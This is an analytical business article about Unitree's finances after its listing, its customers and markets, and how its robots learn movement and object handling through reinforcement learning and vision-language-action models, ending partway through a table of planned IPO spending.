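Unitree made a gross profit of more than a billion yuan in 2025 and a net profit of 278 million yuan. The largest deduction was the 349 million yuan charge for the employee plan's discounted shares.

| 2025 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Gross profit | 1,027.0 |
| Selling costs | −141.2 |
| Research and development | −145.0 |
| Administration, without the share charge | −50.5 |
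| Charge for staff shares | −349.1 |
| Other income and costs | +27.2 |
| Income tax | −90.2 |
| **Net profit** | **278.2** |
| Add back the charge for staff shares | +349.1 |
| Remove other one-off items, after tax | −36.5 |
| **Adjusted net profit** | **590.8** |

The other one-off items were mostly investment gains of 24 million yuan and government grants of 18 million. Unlike these items, tax breaks count toward both profit figures. They were worth 104 million yuan in 2025, mainly because China taxes approved high-technology companies at 15%.

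Unitree initially left the share charge out of its accounts. The company had reasoned that Wang would eventually pass all the shares to staff, so it did not need to record a cost when the plan bought them. It later decided that the plan had already received something of value, and corrected the accounts. The correction left revenue, cash and adjusted profit unchanged, but it changed the result for the first half of 2025 to a loss of 32 million yuan.

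Low research spending also helps explain the high adjusted profit. An investor who took part in early checks on the company told China Securities Journal that its finances were conservative and its research spending restrained. Unitree spent 8.5% of its revenue on research in 2025, while the four competitors averaged 24.7%. Matching that average would have required about 275 million yuan more, equal to nearly half of Unitree's adjusted profit, ignoring any tax effect.

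Some of this difference comes from size, since a company doesn't have to double its research each time its sales double. But Unitree says in the prospectus that it had put relatively little into AI models and had not yet begun collecting real-world training data on a large scale. Some of the 2025 profit therefore came from putting off costs that the company has since begun to pay.

### Sales grew in 2026 while adjusted profit fell

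Unitree published its first quarterly report as a listed company on 28 October 2026. The table combines the report's figures, as given in Zhang (2026), *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%*, with the first-quarter accounts in the prospectus. The second-quarter figures are calculated by subtraction.

| 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Net profit (million yuan) | Adjusted net profit (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier |
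|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 423 | +68% | 50 | 40 | −53% |
| Second quarter | 729 | +39% | 224 | 204 | −6% |
| Third quarter | 665 | +70% | 113 | 105 | −17% |
| Nine months | 1,817 | +56% | 387 | 349 | −19% |

In May, Unitree had already forecast that its adjusted profit for the first half would fall to between 236 and 283 million yuan, from 302 million a year earlier, on revenue of 1,052 to 1,128 million. Revenue came in above the forecast range, at 1,152 million yuan, but adjusted profit was near the bottom of its range, at 244 million.

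Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026) highlights that net profit fell by almost half from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because adjusted profit also fell by about 42% between the same two quarters of 2025, compared with 48% in 2026. The year-on-year decline of 17% is a better measure of what changed.

### How profit rose 270% and fell 19% at the same time

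Net profit for the first nine months rose by 270.5%, while adjusted net profit fell by 18.8%. They moved in opposite directions because the staff share charge reduced only the 2025 net profit, which is the base for the 270.5% increase.

| January to September, million yuan | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted net profit | 430 | 349 |
| Charge for staff shares | −349 | 0 |
| Other one-off items, after tax | +23 | +38 |
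| **Net profit** | **104** | **387** |

That the charge in 2025 and the adjusted profit in 2026 both came to 349 million yuan is a coincidence.

Without the charge, Unitree's net profit for the first nine months of 2025 would have been about 453 million yuan, and the 2026 figure would have been 15% lower. By either measure, the business earned less than it had a year earlier. Unitree attributed the rise in net profit to both higher gross profit and the previous year's charge, but other costs rose by more than gross profit did.

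### Where the extra revenue went

Zhang reports a cost of sales of 836 million yuan for the nine months, up from 470 million. The gross margins follow from these figures:

- 2025: (1,167 − 470) ÷ 1,167 = 59.7%
- 2026: (1,817 − 836) ÷ 1,817 = 54.0%

The 5.7-percentage-point fall in gross margin agrees with Gasgoo's estimate, and the 2025 margin is close to the 59.5% that KrASIA cited from the March prospectus. The lower margin reduced Unitree's gross profit by about 104 million yuan on 2026 revenue.

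| January to September, million yuan | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 697 | 981 | +284 |
| Selling costs | 76 | 230 | +154 |
| Research and development | 90 | 263 | +173 |
| Administration, without the share charge | 32 | 74 | +42 |
| What remains | 499 | 414 | −85 |

Research spending rose the most. Unitree spent almost as much on research in these nine months as in the previous three years combined, and in the third quarter the spending reached 127 million yuan, or 19% of revenue. The company attributed the increase to AI models and the computing power to train them, a larger research team, and new products, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026).

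Selling costs tripled, and their share of revenue rose from 6.5% to 12.7%. Unitree attributed part of the first-quarter increase to publicity around the 2026 Spring Festival gala, and Gasgoo also mentions a larger sales force. Unitree will have to keep paying the sales staff, but the gala spending should not recur until the next gala.

Reported administrative costs fell by more than 80%, from 381 million to 74 million yuan, but excluding the share charge, they more than doubled.

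On a favourable reading, Unitree chose to earn less, so the 19% decline is weak evidence of how much its robots can earn. The company is using money from robots that already sell to develop software for future ones. Its research spending was 14.5% of revenue for the nine months, still well below its competitors' 2025 average. Wang told investors before the listing that this spending would keep rising, according to China Securities Journal.

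Gasgoo is more sceptical, arguing that last year's accounting produced much of the 270% increase and that profitability is not keeping up with sales. The drop in gross margin supports this view, because research and advertising do not affect gross margin. If it had stayed at 59.7%, gross profit would have been 104 million yuan higher, enough to offset the entire fall in adjusted profit even after 15% tax. Research spending alone therefore cannot explain the fall in profit.

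Several things could have lowered the margin. Memory chips became much more expensive in early 2026, the only major change in material prices that Unitree reported in May. Unitree also cut the R1's price by a quarter in June, and cheaper models may have made up more of its sales. Unitree had warned in its prospectus that weaker demand for rented robots could lead to price competition among manufacturers. A price war would probably hurt the margin for longer than high chip prices, which may be temporary.

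### Less cash, more unsold goods

Until 2026, Unitree's operations brought in more cash than it reported in profit. Operating cash flow, the cash from running the business before investments and fundraising, rose from 5 million yuan in 2023 to 192 million in 2024 and 670 million in 2025. The share charge reduced profit but used no cash, and customers usually paid all or part of the price in advance. As it grew, Unitree also had more supplier bills that it had not yet paid.

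Unitree already had plenty of cash before the offering. At the end of 2025 it had no bank loans and held about 2.6 billion yuan in cash, bank deposits and low-risk bank products, which made up four-fifths of its assets. Investors had put in nearly 1.6 billion yuan over the previous two years. After the IPO, its cash balance alone reached 7.35 billion yuan at the end of September 2026.

The money from the listing obscures a decline in Unitree's operating cash flow, which fell by 55% to 194 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Unitree said it had paid more for goods, salaries, research and marketing.

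Unitree's inventory of materials, unfinished robots and unsold goods grew from 368 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 1,019 million nine months later. That is more than the cost of everything Unitree sold in those nine months, and would last about 11 months at the same pace of sales. By the same measure, the inventory at the end of 2025 would have lasted six to seven months. Suppliers in effect financed much of the increase, as the amount Unitree owed them rose from 245 million to 693 million yuan.

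Gasgoo interprets the growing inventory as preparation for upcoming orders. That is plausible for a company whose sales are growing by 70%, and buying memory chips before they became even more expensive would also have made sense. At the end of 2025, three-quarters of the inventory was materials and unfinished products, which Unitree may be able to use in other models. Finished robots are riskier to hold because they lose value whenever the company cuts prices or releases a better version.

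## Who buys the robots, and what do they use them for?

Most of Unitree's humanoids go to people who study robots, teach with them or put on shows. Unitree's May prospectus lists their current uses as research, application development, education, performances and "smart services", a loose category that presumably includes greeting and guiding visitors, but does not list factory work. Many of the same customers buy the robot dogs, which are also used to inspect power equipment and chemical plants. Inspection is the most established practical job for any Unitree robot.

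Industrial uses reportedly account for about 9% of humanoid sales, and much of that share is reception and guiding. The figure is second-hand, so any estimate based on it is rough. Nine percent of the 868 million yuan in humanoid revenue for 2025 is about 78 million yuan, or some 470 robots at the average price. If half of those greet visitors, about 235 humanoids went to inspection, manufacturing or similar work. That is fewer than one in 20 of those sold, and some would still be on trial.

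The answer also depends on what counts as practical work. A humanoid that dances at a shopping centre's opening earns money for its owner and does what the shopping centre paid for. But there are far more jobs in factories and warehouses than in entertainment, so future demand depends heavily on whether the robots can do those jobs too.

### Many small customers

Unitree sells directly to large and small organisations, through dealers, and online through its own shops on sites such as Tmall and Amazon. It also supplies the Chinese online retailer JD.com, which resells the robots from its own warehouses. The table covers robots, components and other products, but not services.

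| Sales by channel, million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, offline | 80.8 | 208.7 | 856.4 | 51.1% |
| Dealers | 56.1 | 138.7 | 640.0 | 38.2% |
| Direct, online | 20.7 | 40.3 | 130.9 | 7.8% |
| Online retailers that hold stock | – | – | 48.9 | 2.9% |

Unitree says its direct offline customers are mainly technology companies, research institutes and universities. These customers accounted for just over half of sales in each of the three years, which fits a business that mostly serves people who develop robots. But their share of sales is an imprecise measure of research use, because a technology company may want a robot for its lobby, and dealers also sell to universities.

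Each sales channel's share of sales barely changed while humanoids rose from 2% of product sales to 52%. Unitree seems to have sold its humanoids through much the same network as its robot dogs, probably to many of the same kinds of buyers.

Unitree doesn't depend heavily on any single customer. The table shows the five largest customers in each year, and a dash means the customer was not among them. Unitree identifies most of them only by a letter.

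| Purchases, million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer N (Europe) | – | – | 52.9 |
| JD.com | – | – | 48.9 |
| Customer A (Asia, outside mainland China) | 4.1 | 14.4 | 42.8 |
| Beijing Chaoyuan Shidai Technology | – | – | 30.7 |
| Customer B (Asia, outside mainland China) | 3.6 | 10.7 | 30.0 |
| Customer Q (North America) | – | 8.8 | – |
| Customer C (Europe) | 4.1 | 7.8 | – |
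| Customer A1 (China) | 3.3 | 7.2 | – |
| Customer D (North America) | 5.1 | – | – |
| **Five largest together** | **20.2** | **48.9** | **205.3** |
| **Share of revenue** | **12.7%** | **12.5%** | **12.1%** |

Customers A and B were among Unitree's largest customers every year, so at least some large buyers are repeat customers. A's purchases grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025, roughly in line with Unitree's revenue. Unitree says none of its largest customers is a related party.

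Unitree's largest customer in 2025 brought in 3.1% of revenue, so losing it would do little damage. A bigger danger is that thousands of unrelated customers could lose interest at about the same time, because many of them have the same reason for buying. Unitree links its rapid growth to the worldwide surge of interest since early 2025 in embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a machine's body, and warns that this interest is cooling.

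### Laboratories that program the robots

A university group that studies walking or grasping can buy a programmable G1 or Go2 instead of spending research time building its own robot. The researchers can train a control program on a simulated copy of the robot using reinforcement learning, in which the program tries many movements and gets a reward for the successful ones. They then load the program onto the real robot and see where it fails.

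Unitree publishes much of the software for this work. By the end of February 2026 it had released 43 open-source projects, including tools for simulation, for training and for recording data while a person controls the robot remotely. Laboratories that own the same robot can build on each other's code, which gives other laboratories a reason to buy one. Unitree says releasing the code also brings it improvements to its algorithms.

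Prices also suggest that developers are important customers. In 2025, Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of almost twice the basic G1's starting price in China, which was 85,000 yuan according to the prospectus. Buyers who only wanted a robot to walk and dance could have bought the basic G1 for much less.

The eventual size of the research market is harder to estimate. Most laboratories probably need only a handful of robots, although they may replace them when better ones come out. Companies that train AI models for robots could need many more, because they have to collect recordings of robots handling objects. Unitree sells the G1-D for this work. It has a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base and comes with software for processing data and for training and testing models. Research demand could therefore keep growing for some years even if no robots replace workers.

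### Shows and the rental trade

The best-known performances by Unitree's robots are at television galas, but the robots also appear at commercial events. In May 2025, the G1 was the only model in a televised robot fighting contest. In December, six G1s danced behind the singer Wang Leehom at a concert in Chengdu and did somersaults.

Most event organisers need a robot for a day or a weekend, so renting makes more sense than buying. Unitree earns little from rentals, which belong to a group of services that made up 1.4% of its revenue in 2025. It benefits from rental demand mainly when rental firms buy robots from it or its dealers, and those purchases count as ordinary robot sales.

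A rental firm's profit depends on the going rate. If it buys a basic G1 for 85,000 yuan and each booking leaves 5,000 yuan after transport and staff costs, it will recover the purchase price in 17 bookings. With more rental firms competing and audiences less curious, a booking might leave only 1,000 yuan, and the firm would need 85 bookings. These per-booking amounts are invented, but they illustrate why rental firms can rush to buy robots during a boom and stop when rates fall.

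Unitree treats rental as short-term demand. If that demand cools, the price competition the company warns of could start in at least two ways. Rental firms could sell their idle robots second-hand, competing with new ones, and manufacturers that expanded production for the boom could cut prices to keep their sales up.

Robot sales can fall while the number of shows stays the same. For example, rental firms that together own 1,000 robots and replace a quarter of them each year would normally buy 250 a year. In a year when they expanded their fleets by half, they would buy 750, including replacements. Once they had 1,500 robots and stopped expanding, they would need only 375 replacements a year, so their purchases would halve even with as many bookings as before. Sales to rental firms depend on how fast the rental market is growing, so strong sales in a boom year are weak evidence of sales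 in later years.

Despite any cooling, Unitree's overall revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was still 70% higher than a year earlier. The lower gross margin could be an early sign of price competition, but it has other possible causes.

### Households and shops

The Go2 robot dog is the Unitree robot that households are most likely to own. It can follow its owner, avoid obstacles and respond to speech, and it runs for two to four hours on a charge. JD.com began selling Unitree's consumer robot dogs at the end of 2024. In 2025 it spent 48.9 million yuan with Unitree, enough to buy nearly 5,000 of the cheapest Go2 at the launch price of 9,997 yuan. The true number could differ considerably, because JD.com presumably pays a wholesale price and also buys more expensive versions.

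If JD.com bought roughly 5,000 robot dogs, it accounted for about a fifth of the 23,037 that Unitree sold in 2025 but only 7% of the revenue from them. Unit sales therefore make the household market look more important to Unitree than it is.

JD.com's role also makes the sales figures lag behind production. Unitree records a sale only after JD.com settles the account, so robots waiting in JD.com's warehouses still count as unsold. Unitree made almost 3,000 more robot dogs in 2025 than it sold, and it says this inventory is the main reason for the lower ratio of sales to production.

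The market research company IDC estimated that consumer-grade models made up 72.1% of the roughly 20,000 quadrupeds shipped worldwide in 2024, according to Unitree's prospectus. "Consumer-grade" refers to the type of robot, so this figure doesn't measure the share sold to consumers. Schools and laboratories also buy the consumer-grade Go2, and IDC named education and entertainment as the main uses.

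Unitree acknowledges that consumers have no essential need for general-purpose robots outside certain uses. It hopes robot dogs will keep older people and children company, but says the robots must first be able to interact more naturally. For now, its Go2 robot dog is mostly a toy, a teaching aid or a hobbyist's project.

Shops and offices can use a humanoid to receive visitors or show them around, which doesn't require legs. A humanoid upper body on wheels costs less, runs longer on flat floors and is less likely to fall, so Unitree expects this design to be among the first used regularly for reception, guiding and logistics.

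### Power grids and oil companies

Robot dogs suit inspection work because they only have to walk around and carry sensors, which requires no hands. In a substation or refinery, a robot dog can follow a route and collect data on the equipment with cameras, lidar and gas detectors, which spares workers a tiring and sometimes dangerous round. Fire and rescue services can also use robot dogs to search places that are unsafe for people.

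These customers need a sturdier machine than the Go2. The B2 can carry more than 40 kilograms while walking, climb a 40-centimetre step and work at temperatures from −20 to 55°C. It can walk more than 15 kilometres with a 20-kilogram load. The smaller A2 has two batteries that staff can change without switching the robot off, which is useful for daily rounds.

The industrial users Unitree names include State Grid, China Southern Power Grid, the oil companies CNPC and Sinopec, the steelmaker Baowu, Amazon and the German chemical company BASF. Unitree describes their activity as 验证应用, roughly "use for validation", which suggests trials more than routine work. Some of these companies may have moved beyond trials.

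None of the five Chinese industrial groups can have bought more than 30.0 million yuan of products directly from Unitree in 2025, or 1.8% of its revenue. Only two of Unitree's five largest customers that year were Chinese, and it names them as JD.com and Beijing Chaoyuan. The customer list combines purchases by companies under the same control, so a group's subsidiaries are not counted separately. The five groups may have bought more through dealers, and foreign groups such as Amazon could be among the customers identified only by letter.

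Two of these users, CNPC and China Southern Power Grid, also bought shares in the offering through their investment arms. Based on the amounts reported in China Securities Journal, each paid at least four and a half times the most its group could have spent directly on Unitree's products in 2025. These investments could lead to larger orders, but so far they are better evidence that the two groups expect Unitree to do well than that they depend on its robots.

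### Research and shows first, factories later?

Du (2026) reports in *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降*, an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin, that the robots mainly serve niches such as commercial performances and research, and have yet to enter production on a large scale or show their real value there. Wang also said publicly in August that factory work could not be rolled out widely for now, according to a Caixin headline from the day after the listing.

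Unitree hardly disputes these facts. It says in its prospectus that most humanoids on the market are still at the testing stage, and that human workers, industrial robots and other automated equipment are better value in many industrial settings. But it draws a different conclusion, expecting most demand in the short and medium term to come from research, education, performances and services, with factories and homes following later.

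This order makes sense for a technology that still fails often. A laboratory can learn from a robot that falls over. A show takes place on a prepared stage, with movements the robots have practised many times in simulation. A factory needs a robot that works for hours at a steady speed and copes when a part is out of place, which current AI models and robot hands cannot do reliably.

Unitree also argues that the skills its robots use on stage will carry over to industry. The software that coordinates a group of dancing robots could direct robots in a warehouse, and a robot that can vault over a table should be better at moving through tight spaces and climbing stairs. This is plausible for movement and balance but less convincing for assembly, where much of the difficulty is in recognising objects and handling them precisely, and dancing gives a robot little practice at either.

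The robot dogs are the closest precedent for humanoids. They moved from research into industrial inspection about five years after the first model. But Unitree still describes quadruped technology as mainly in development and in trial use in special settings. Elsewhere in the prospectus, it claims large-scale use in many industries, which is hard to reconcile with the modest purchases by its best-known industrial users. On the same timetable, humanoids would start regular industrial work around 2028 and would still be far from common in the early 2030s. More money is going into humanoids than went into robot dogs at the same stage, which could speed up adoption, but most factory jobs are harder than inspection.

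A robot for a demanding job needs the right battery life, cooling and weight, and Unitree says it lacks the staff and money to develop special versions for many uses. The offering has eased the shortage of money, but a competitor that concentrates on a single industry could still develop a suitable robot for it before Unitree does.

In early 2026, Unitree tested an AI model in its own factory that could assemble joint motors and do other tasks on its own. This is production work, but Unitree can adapt its own workshop to its robots more easily than a customer could. People still do most of the assembly. Unitree plans to build automated production lines so that it needs fewer contract workers, but it does not mention humanoids when describing that plan.

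## What can the robots do on their own, and what is the new money for?

Unitree's robots can balance, run, dance and do flips without a person controlling each joint. They can also do a growing number of household tasks that Unitree has trained them for. But they often fail when an object or a room differs slightly from those in their training, which is one reason so few of them work in factories. Unitree plans to spend about 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) from the offering on AI models that could handle such differences.

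### Body, motion control and "brain"

In its prospectus, Unitree divides a robot's technology into three parts:

- The body is the physical machine, including its frame, its motors and the wiring that carries signals between them.
- Motion control, the "cerebellum", keeps the robot upright and coordinates its joints.
- The "brain" understands requests, makes decisions and plans tasks.

Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch a cup from the kitchen. The "brain" has to recognise the cup, work out that the robot must first walk to the table, and choose where to grip. Motion control turns those decisions into joint movements and keeps the robot from tipping over as it lifts the cup. The body limits how much the robot can carry and how long it can work before it overheats or its battery runs out.

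Unitree considers its motion control among the best in the world, and builds it into the robots it sells. Its general-purpose AI models, which would serve as the robots' "brain", are much less advanced. As of May 2026, the company had not yet put them into its products on a large scale, and it noted that such models were still being researched and tested worldwide. The G1 and some other robots include a language model that lets them hold a conversation, but they may be unable to do the physical tasks they can describe.

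### How a robot learns to run or do a flip

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that laboratories use on the G1, is also the usual way to teach a robot acrobatics. It typically works like this:

1. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot with the same weight, joint limits and motor strength.
2. A control program called a policy reads the simulated sensors, which measure the joint angles and the tilt of the body. It then sets a target angle for each joint, often about 50 times a second.
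3. The simulator calculates what happens next and gives the policy a score, the reward. For running, it might add points for forward speed, subtract a few for wasted energy and subtract many for a fall.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring choices become more likely, and the simulated robot tries again.

The algorithm maximises the total of present and future rewards:

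r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the policy makes 50 choices a second, a reward one second away still counts for about 60% of its value. A robot can therefore learn to crouch before a jump, because crouching earns nothing itself but leads to the reward for a good landing.

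For a dance or a flip, engineers usually start with a reference movement, recorded from a person or drawn by an animator. The policy earns points for matching the reference posture at each moment without falling over. A computer can simulate thousands of robots at once, so a policy can get years of practice in a few days without damaging real robots in falls.

The policy then has to work on a real robot, which never behaves exactly like the simulated one. The floor may be more slippery, or the motors may weaken as they warm up. Engineers therefore vary such properties at random during training and give the simulated robot an occasional push. A policy that copes with these variations has a good chance of working on the real robot. The engineers copy it onto the robot's computer, see where it fails, correct the simulation and train again.

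Unitree has quickly improved its robots' running and jumping. Its full-size H1 did a standing backflip in early 2024, which the company calls the first by an electric humanoid. The H1's running speed rose from just over 5 metres per second in 2025 to 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres an hour, in 2026.

### Why acrobatics do not teach a robot to handle objects

Training a policy for running requires simulating only the robot's body, which Unitree designed and can describe precisely, and the floor, which is fairly easy to simulate. A kitchen is much harder to simulate accurately because it contains hundreds of objects that differ in shape, weight and grip, and some, such as towels and plastic bags, change shape when the robot touches them.

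Rewards are also harder to define for household tasks. A simulator can measure forward speed directly, but scoring a tidy kitchen requires a rule for where everything belongs. Many running and dancing policies don't use camera images, so a robot can land a flip without having learned what a cup looks like or how firmly to hold one.

Walking and handling objects at the same time is harder still. The research paper *WholeBodyVLA* gives two reasons: there are few recordings of people remotely operating humanoids, and controllers trained by reinforcement learning are not precise or stable enough. The robot in its tests came from AgiBot, a competitor of Unitree, but the problem is general. If a humanoid leans one degree too far, a hand 60 centimetres from its waist moves by about a centimetre, which may be enough to miss the handle of a cup.

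Wang described a similar problem at the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026, the day after the listing. He said movements can go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’*). He also admitted that Unitree's robots were less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task.

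### Who was in control during the demonstrations

Unitree says that AI drove the 16 dancing H1s at the 2025 Spring Festival gala and that control of the martial arts group in 2026 was fully autonomous. Both claims could be true of a routine that people planned in advance. Nobody could have steered 25 robots through a fast routine by hand, so each one had to keep its own balance and timing. But the robots did not decide to vault over a table or work out how to do it. They had practised the movement, and the table stood where the routine required it.

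Races mainly test motors and balance. At the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, Unitree won 11 medals, more than any other company. Its H1 won the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the 4 × 100 metre relay, and the smaller G1 won the 100-metre obstacle race in 33.71 seconds. Unitree does not say in its account of the Games whether people steered the robots, so the medals are weak evidence of what the robots can do unaided.

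Fighting is a more interesting case, because an opponent's moves are harder to plan for. In the televised contest of May 2025, people steered the G1s by remote control. On 7 September 2026, Unitree published a 38-second video of a G1 sparring with a human boxer. The robot blocks punches, steps back from a kick and throws a punch. Unitree calls this the first fully autonomous humanoid fight controlled in real time by a world model, an AI model that predicts what will happen next.

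If that description is accurate, the G1's task was harder than the gala routines, since it had to react to a person within a fraction of a second. The video shows no remote control or virtual-reality headset, and Unitree says it did not speed up the footage. But viewers cannot tell how many attempts the company made, or whether the boxer kept to a few agreed moves.

Unitree also uses the word "autonomous" for household work. In July 2026 it released a video of a robot tidying cushions and clothes, opening a drawer, and finding and taking out a box of medicine. *宇树科技发布UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3模型* (王, 2026) reports the company's claim that the robot did all this without help. This kind of demonstration is more relevant to future jobs than a backflip, although a company can still choose the room, the objects and the best take.

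### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

For household tasks, Unitree and its competitors use models that learn mainly from recordings. One common type is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. To put a pen in a box, it would go through these steps:

1. The model receives the instruction, the latest camera image and usually the current joint angles.
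2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from very large numbers of images and texts, connects the words "pen" and "box" with objects in the image.
3. An additional part, the action head, produces a short series of movements, for example for the next second.
4. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes a new image and starts again.

People provide the training examples, even for a robot that nobody steers later. An operator steers the robot remotely while it records its camera images and joint movements. The model then receives a recorded image and instruction and predicts the operator's next movement. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual movements.

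A weakness of this method is that small errors can build up. If the hand ends up slightly to the left of where an operator would have put it, the next camera image looks different from the recordings. The model's next prediction is then less reliable, which can push the hand further off course. Recordings that include mistakes and corrections help, but they can't cover every possible kitchen.

Unitree released a model of this kind, VLA-0, in January 2026. According to the project page, *UnifoLM-VLA-0*, the company started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained it to find objects in images, judge their positions in space, predict paths and split tasks into steps.

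Unitree then added about 340 hours of recordings from real robots, selected from open datasets. The model had to imitate movements, predict how a movement would change the scene, and infer which movement had caused a change. This is meant to teach the model how robots and objects affect each other.

### Predicting the result before moving

Unitree's other approach, the world-model-action model, adds a prediction between the image and the movement. The company published its first such model, WMA-0, in September 2025. The model's central part is a video generator that shows what will probably happen next.

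According to Unitree's *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025), the company first trained an existing video generator on Open-X, a large shared collection of robot recordings. Given an image and an instruction, the generator learned to produce a video of a robot carrying out the instruction. Unitree then used five of its own datasets to train the generator to respond to a planned series of robot movements as well.

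In decision mode, the finished model predicts the next moments of a task, and an action head uses that prediction to choose the robot's movements. In simulation mode, it takes an image and a series of planned movements and generates a video of the result. Engineers can use these videos as extra training data, which takes less work than having a person operate a robot for hours.

A generated video can look convincing and still be physically wrong. If a cup stays in the robot's hand in the video but would slip out in reality, a robot that learns from the video will learn the wrong grip. Unitree's project page shows predicted and real videos side by side but gives no success rates for real robots.

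In September 2026 Unitree combined both approaches in WLA-1.0, short for "world-language-action". The model links image understanding, a prediction of how the scene will change, and the choice of movements.

### What the models have achieved in tests

All of Unitree's models in this family have names beginning with "UnifoLM".

| Model | Published | Robot data used | Main evidence from Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
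| WMA-0 | September 2025 | Open-X and five Unitree datasets | Predicted videos next to real ones |
| VLA-0 | January 2026 | About 340 hours, plus recordings of 12 tasks on the G1 | 98.7% in a simulated test; 12 tasks on a G1 |
| OminiA-0.3 | July 2026 | – | Video of household and care tasks |
| X2-1.0 | September 2026 | – | 38-second sparring video |
| WLA-1.0 | September 2026 | About 2,500 hours | 64 tasks on real robots; image tests |

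VLA-0 averaged a 98.7% success rate on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The next-best model in Unitree's comparison, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 97.1%, and two others were within half a point of that. Several models now score so close to 100% that LIBERO no longer distinguishes them well. It also does not test whether a humanoid can keep its balance while using its hands.

A single version of VLA-0 learned 12 types of task on a real G1. Unitree says the model completed all of them reliably, even when someone disturbed the robot, but does not say how often it failed. The model had learned from recordings of the same 12 types of task, so the result mainly shows that one model can learn several jobs at once.

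The published numbers for WLA-1.0 mostly concern its image understanding. This part has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model), and Unitree trained it on more than 5 million examples. It beat the other open models in Unitree's comparison on 7 of 16 tests, as 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports. On some tests it also beat GPT-6 Astra, a far more general model from OpenAI:

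| Test | Unitree's model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Where2Place (marking where an object should go) | 82.0 | 69.0 |
| EmbSpatial (judging where objects are in relation to each other) | 88.9 | 83.3 |

These are good results for a small model. A robot needs to know where a cup should go before it can put it there, but both tests only require answers about pictures and don't involve moving objects.

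The 64 tasks are closer to real work. Of these, 54 take place at a table and only 10 involve the whole body, which fits the difficulties *WholeBodyVLA* describes. WLA-1.0 can control a two-fingered gripper and several five-fingered hands. Unitree's videos show the robot making a bed, tidying a shoe rack, taking food out of a microwave and putting clothes in a washing machine.

One of the longest tasks is taking out the rubbish, which 金融界's *宇树科技开源人形机器人基础模型，可驱动机器人完成64项全身移动和桌面操作任务* (2026) describes. The robot walks to a coffee table, picks up a bottle, bends down and drops it into a rubbish bag. It lifts the bag with its right hand, passes it to its left and walks to a pedal bin. It presses the pedal with its right foot, holds the lid open with its right hand and drops the bag in.

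That makes about nine steps. If the robot succeeded at each step 95% of the time, and any failure ruined the task, it would complete the task in 63% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed in 91%. A viewer couldn't tell these two robots apart from a single successful video, but the difference would matter a great deal to a customer. 金融界's article gives no success rates for the 64 tasks.

According to the same article, Wang said that many robot models can succeed 100% of the time in a fixed setting if they have enough data, but that their success rate falls sharply when the objects or surroundings change a little. This helps explain why adoption is slow despite the impressive videos. The article is labeled as AI-generated, so its details deserve some caution, but the remark fits Wang's admission that the robots need retraining for each new task.

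The best evidence would therefore be a success rate over many attempts, in rooms and with objects that were not in the training data, ideally measured by people outside Unitree. Unitree has made such outside tests easier by publishing some of its models and data. Others can download and adapt VLA-0, though the licence in Unitree's *UnifoLM-VLA-0* (2026) rules out commercial use. The first parts of WLA-1.0 went online on 11 September 2026. Unitree has not released the code of OminiA, according to *Welcome, UnifoLM OminiA!* on the directory site humanoid.guide.

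In early 2026 the company also began publishing a dataset of people remotely operating a G1's whole body. Unitree lists 89,100 rows of data for collecting clothes, 157,000 for picking up a pillow and 119,000 for loading a washing machine. If each row is one moment in a recording made at 30 images a second, the set for each task lasts about 50 to 90 minutes. *VioLA* (2026), an outside paper on learning humanoid control from human data, cites the dataset.

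### A late start on the "brain"

Unitree says in its prospectus that its early research focused on the body and motion control. It began increasing its work on the "brain" in 2024, but this remained a fairly small part of its research spending through 2025. By then it had not collected real-world data or trained robots in factories on a large scale.

The company explains that it was unclear which technical approach was best and which kind of data was most useful. This explanation has some merit. Unitree itself moved from WMA-0 to VLA-0 to WLA-1.0 within a year, and 智东西 quotes the Nvidia researcher Jim Fan as declaring that vision-language-action models are dead and that world-action models are their successors. A company that had spent heavily on one design in 2023 might have had to start again. Waiting also let Unitree build on free models such as Alibaba's.

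The need for data is a stronger reason not to wait. Recordings of robots at work remain useful when the model design changes, and a company that starts late cannot download those its rivals keep private. Several Chinese rivals had already begun collecting more recordings.

Even so, a company of Unitree's size could collect 2,500 hours of recordings. Ten robots recording for eight hours a day would produce that much in about a month, not counting unusable attempts. That averages 39 hours for each of the 64 tasks. Getting enough variety is harder, because a robot learns less about other kitchens from 39 hours in one kitchen than from one hour in each of 39 kitchens.

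Unitree had also started to buy more computing power before the listing. Its prospectus lists five cloud-service contracts with stated amounts, signed between August 2024 and December 2025 and totaling about 107 million yuan. The prospectus does not give their purpose, but training AI models is the most likely main use.

### Where the 4.2 billion yuan is supposed to go

The table shows how Unitree's prospectus divides the planned 4.202 billion yuan among the four projects, rounded to the nearest million.

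| Million yuan | AI models | Robot bodies | New products | Factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | – | 655 | – | 309 | 964 |
| Equipment | 402 | 110 | 51 | 209 | 772 |
| Research staff | 721 | 185 | 228 | – | 1,134 |
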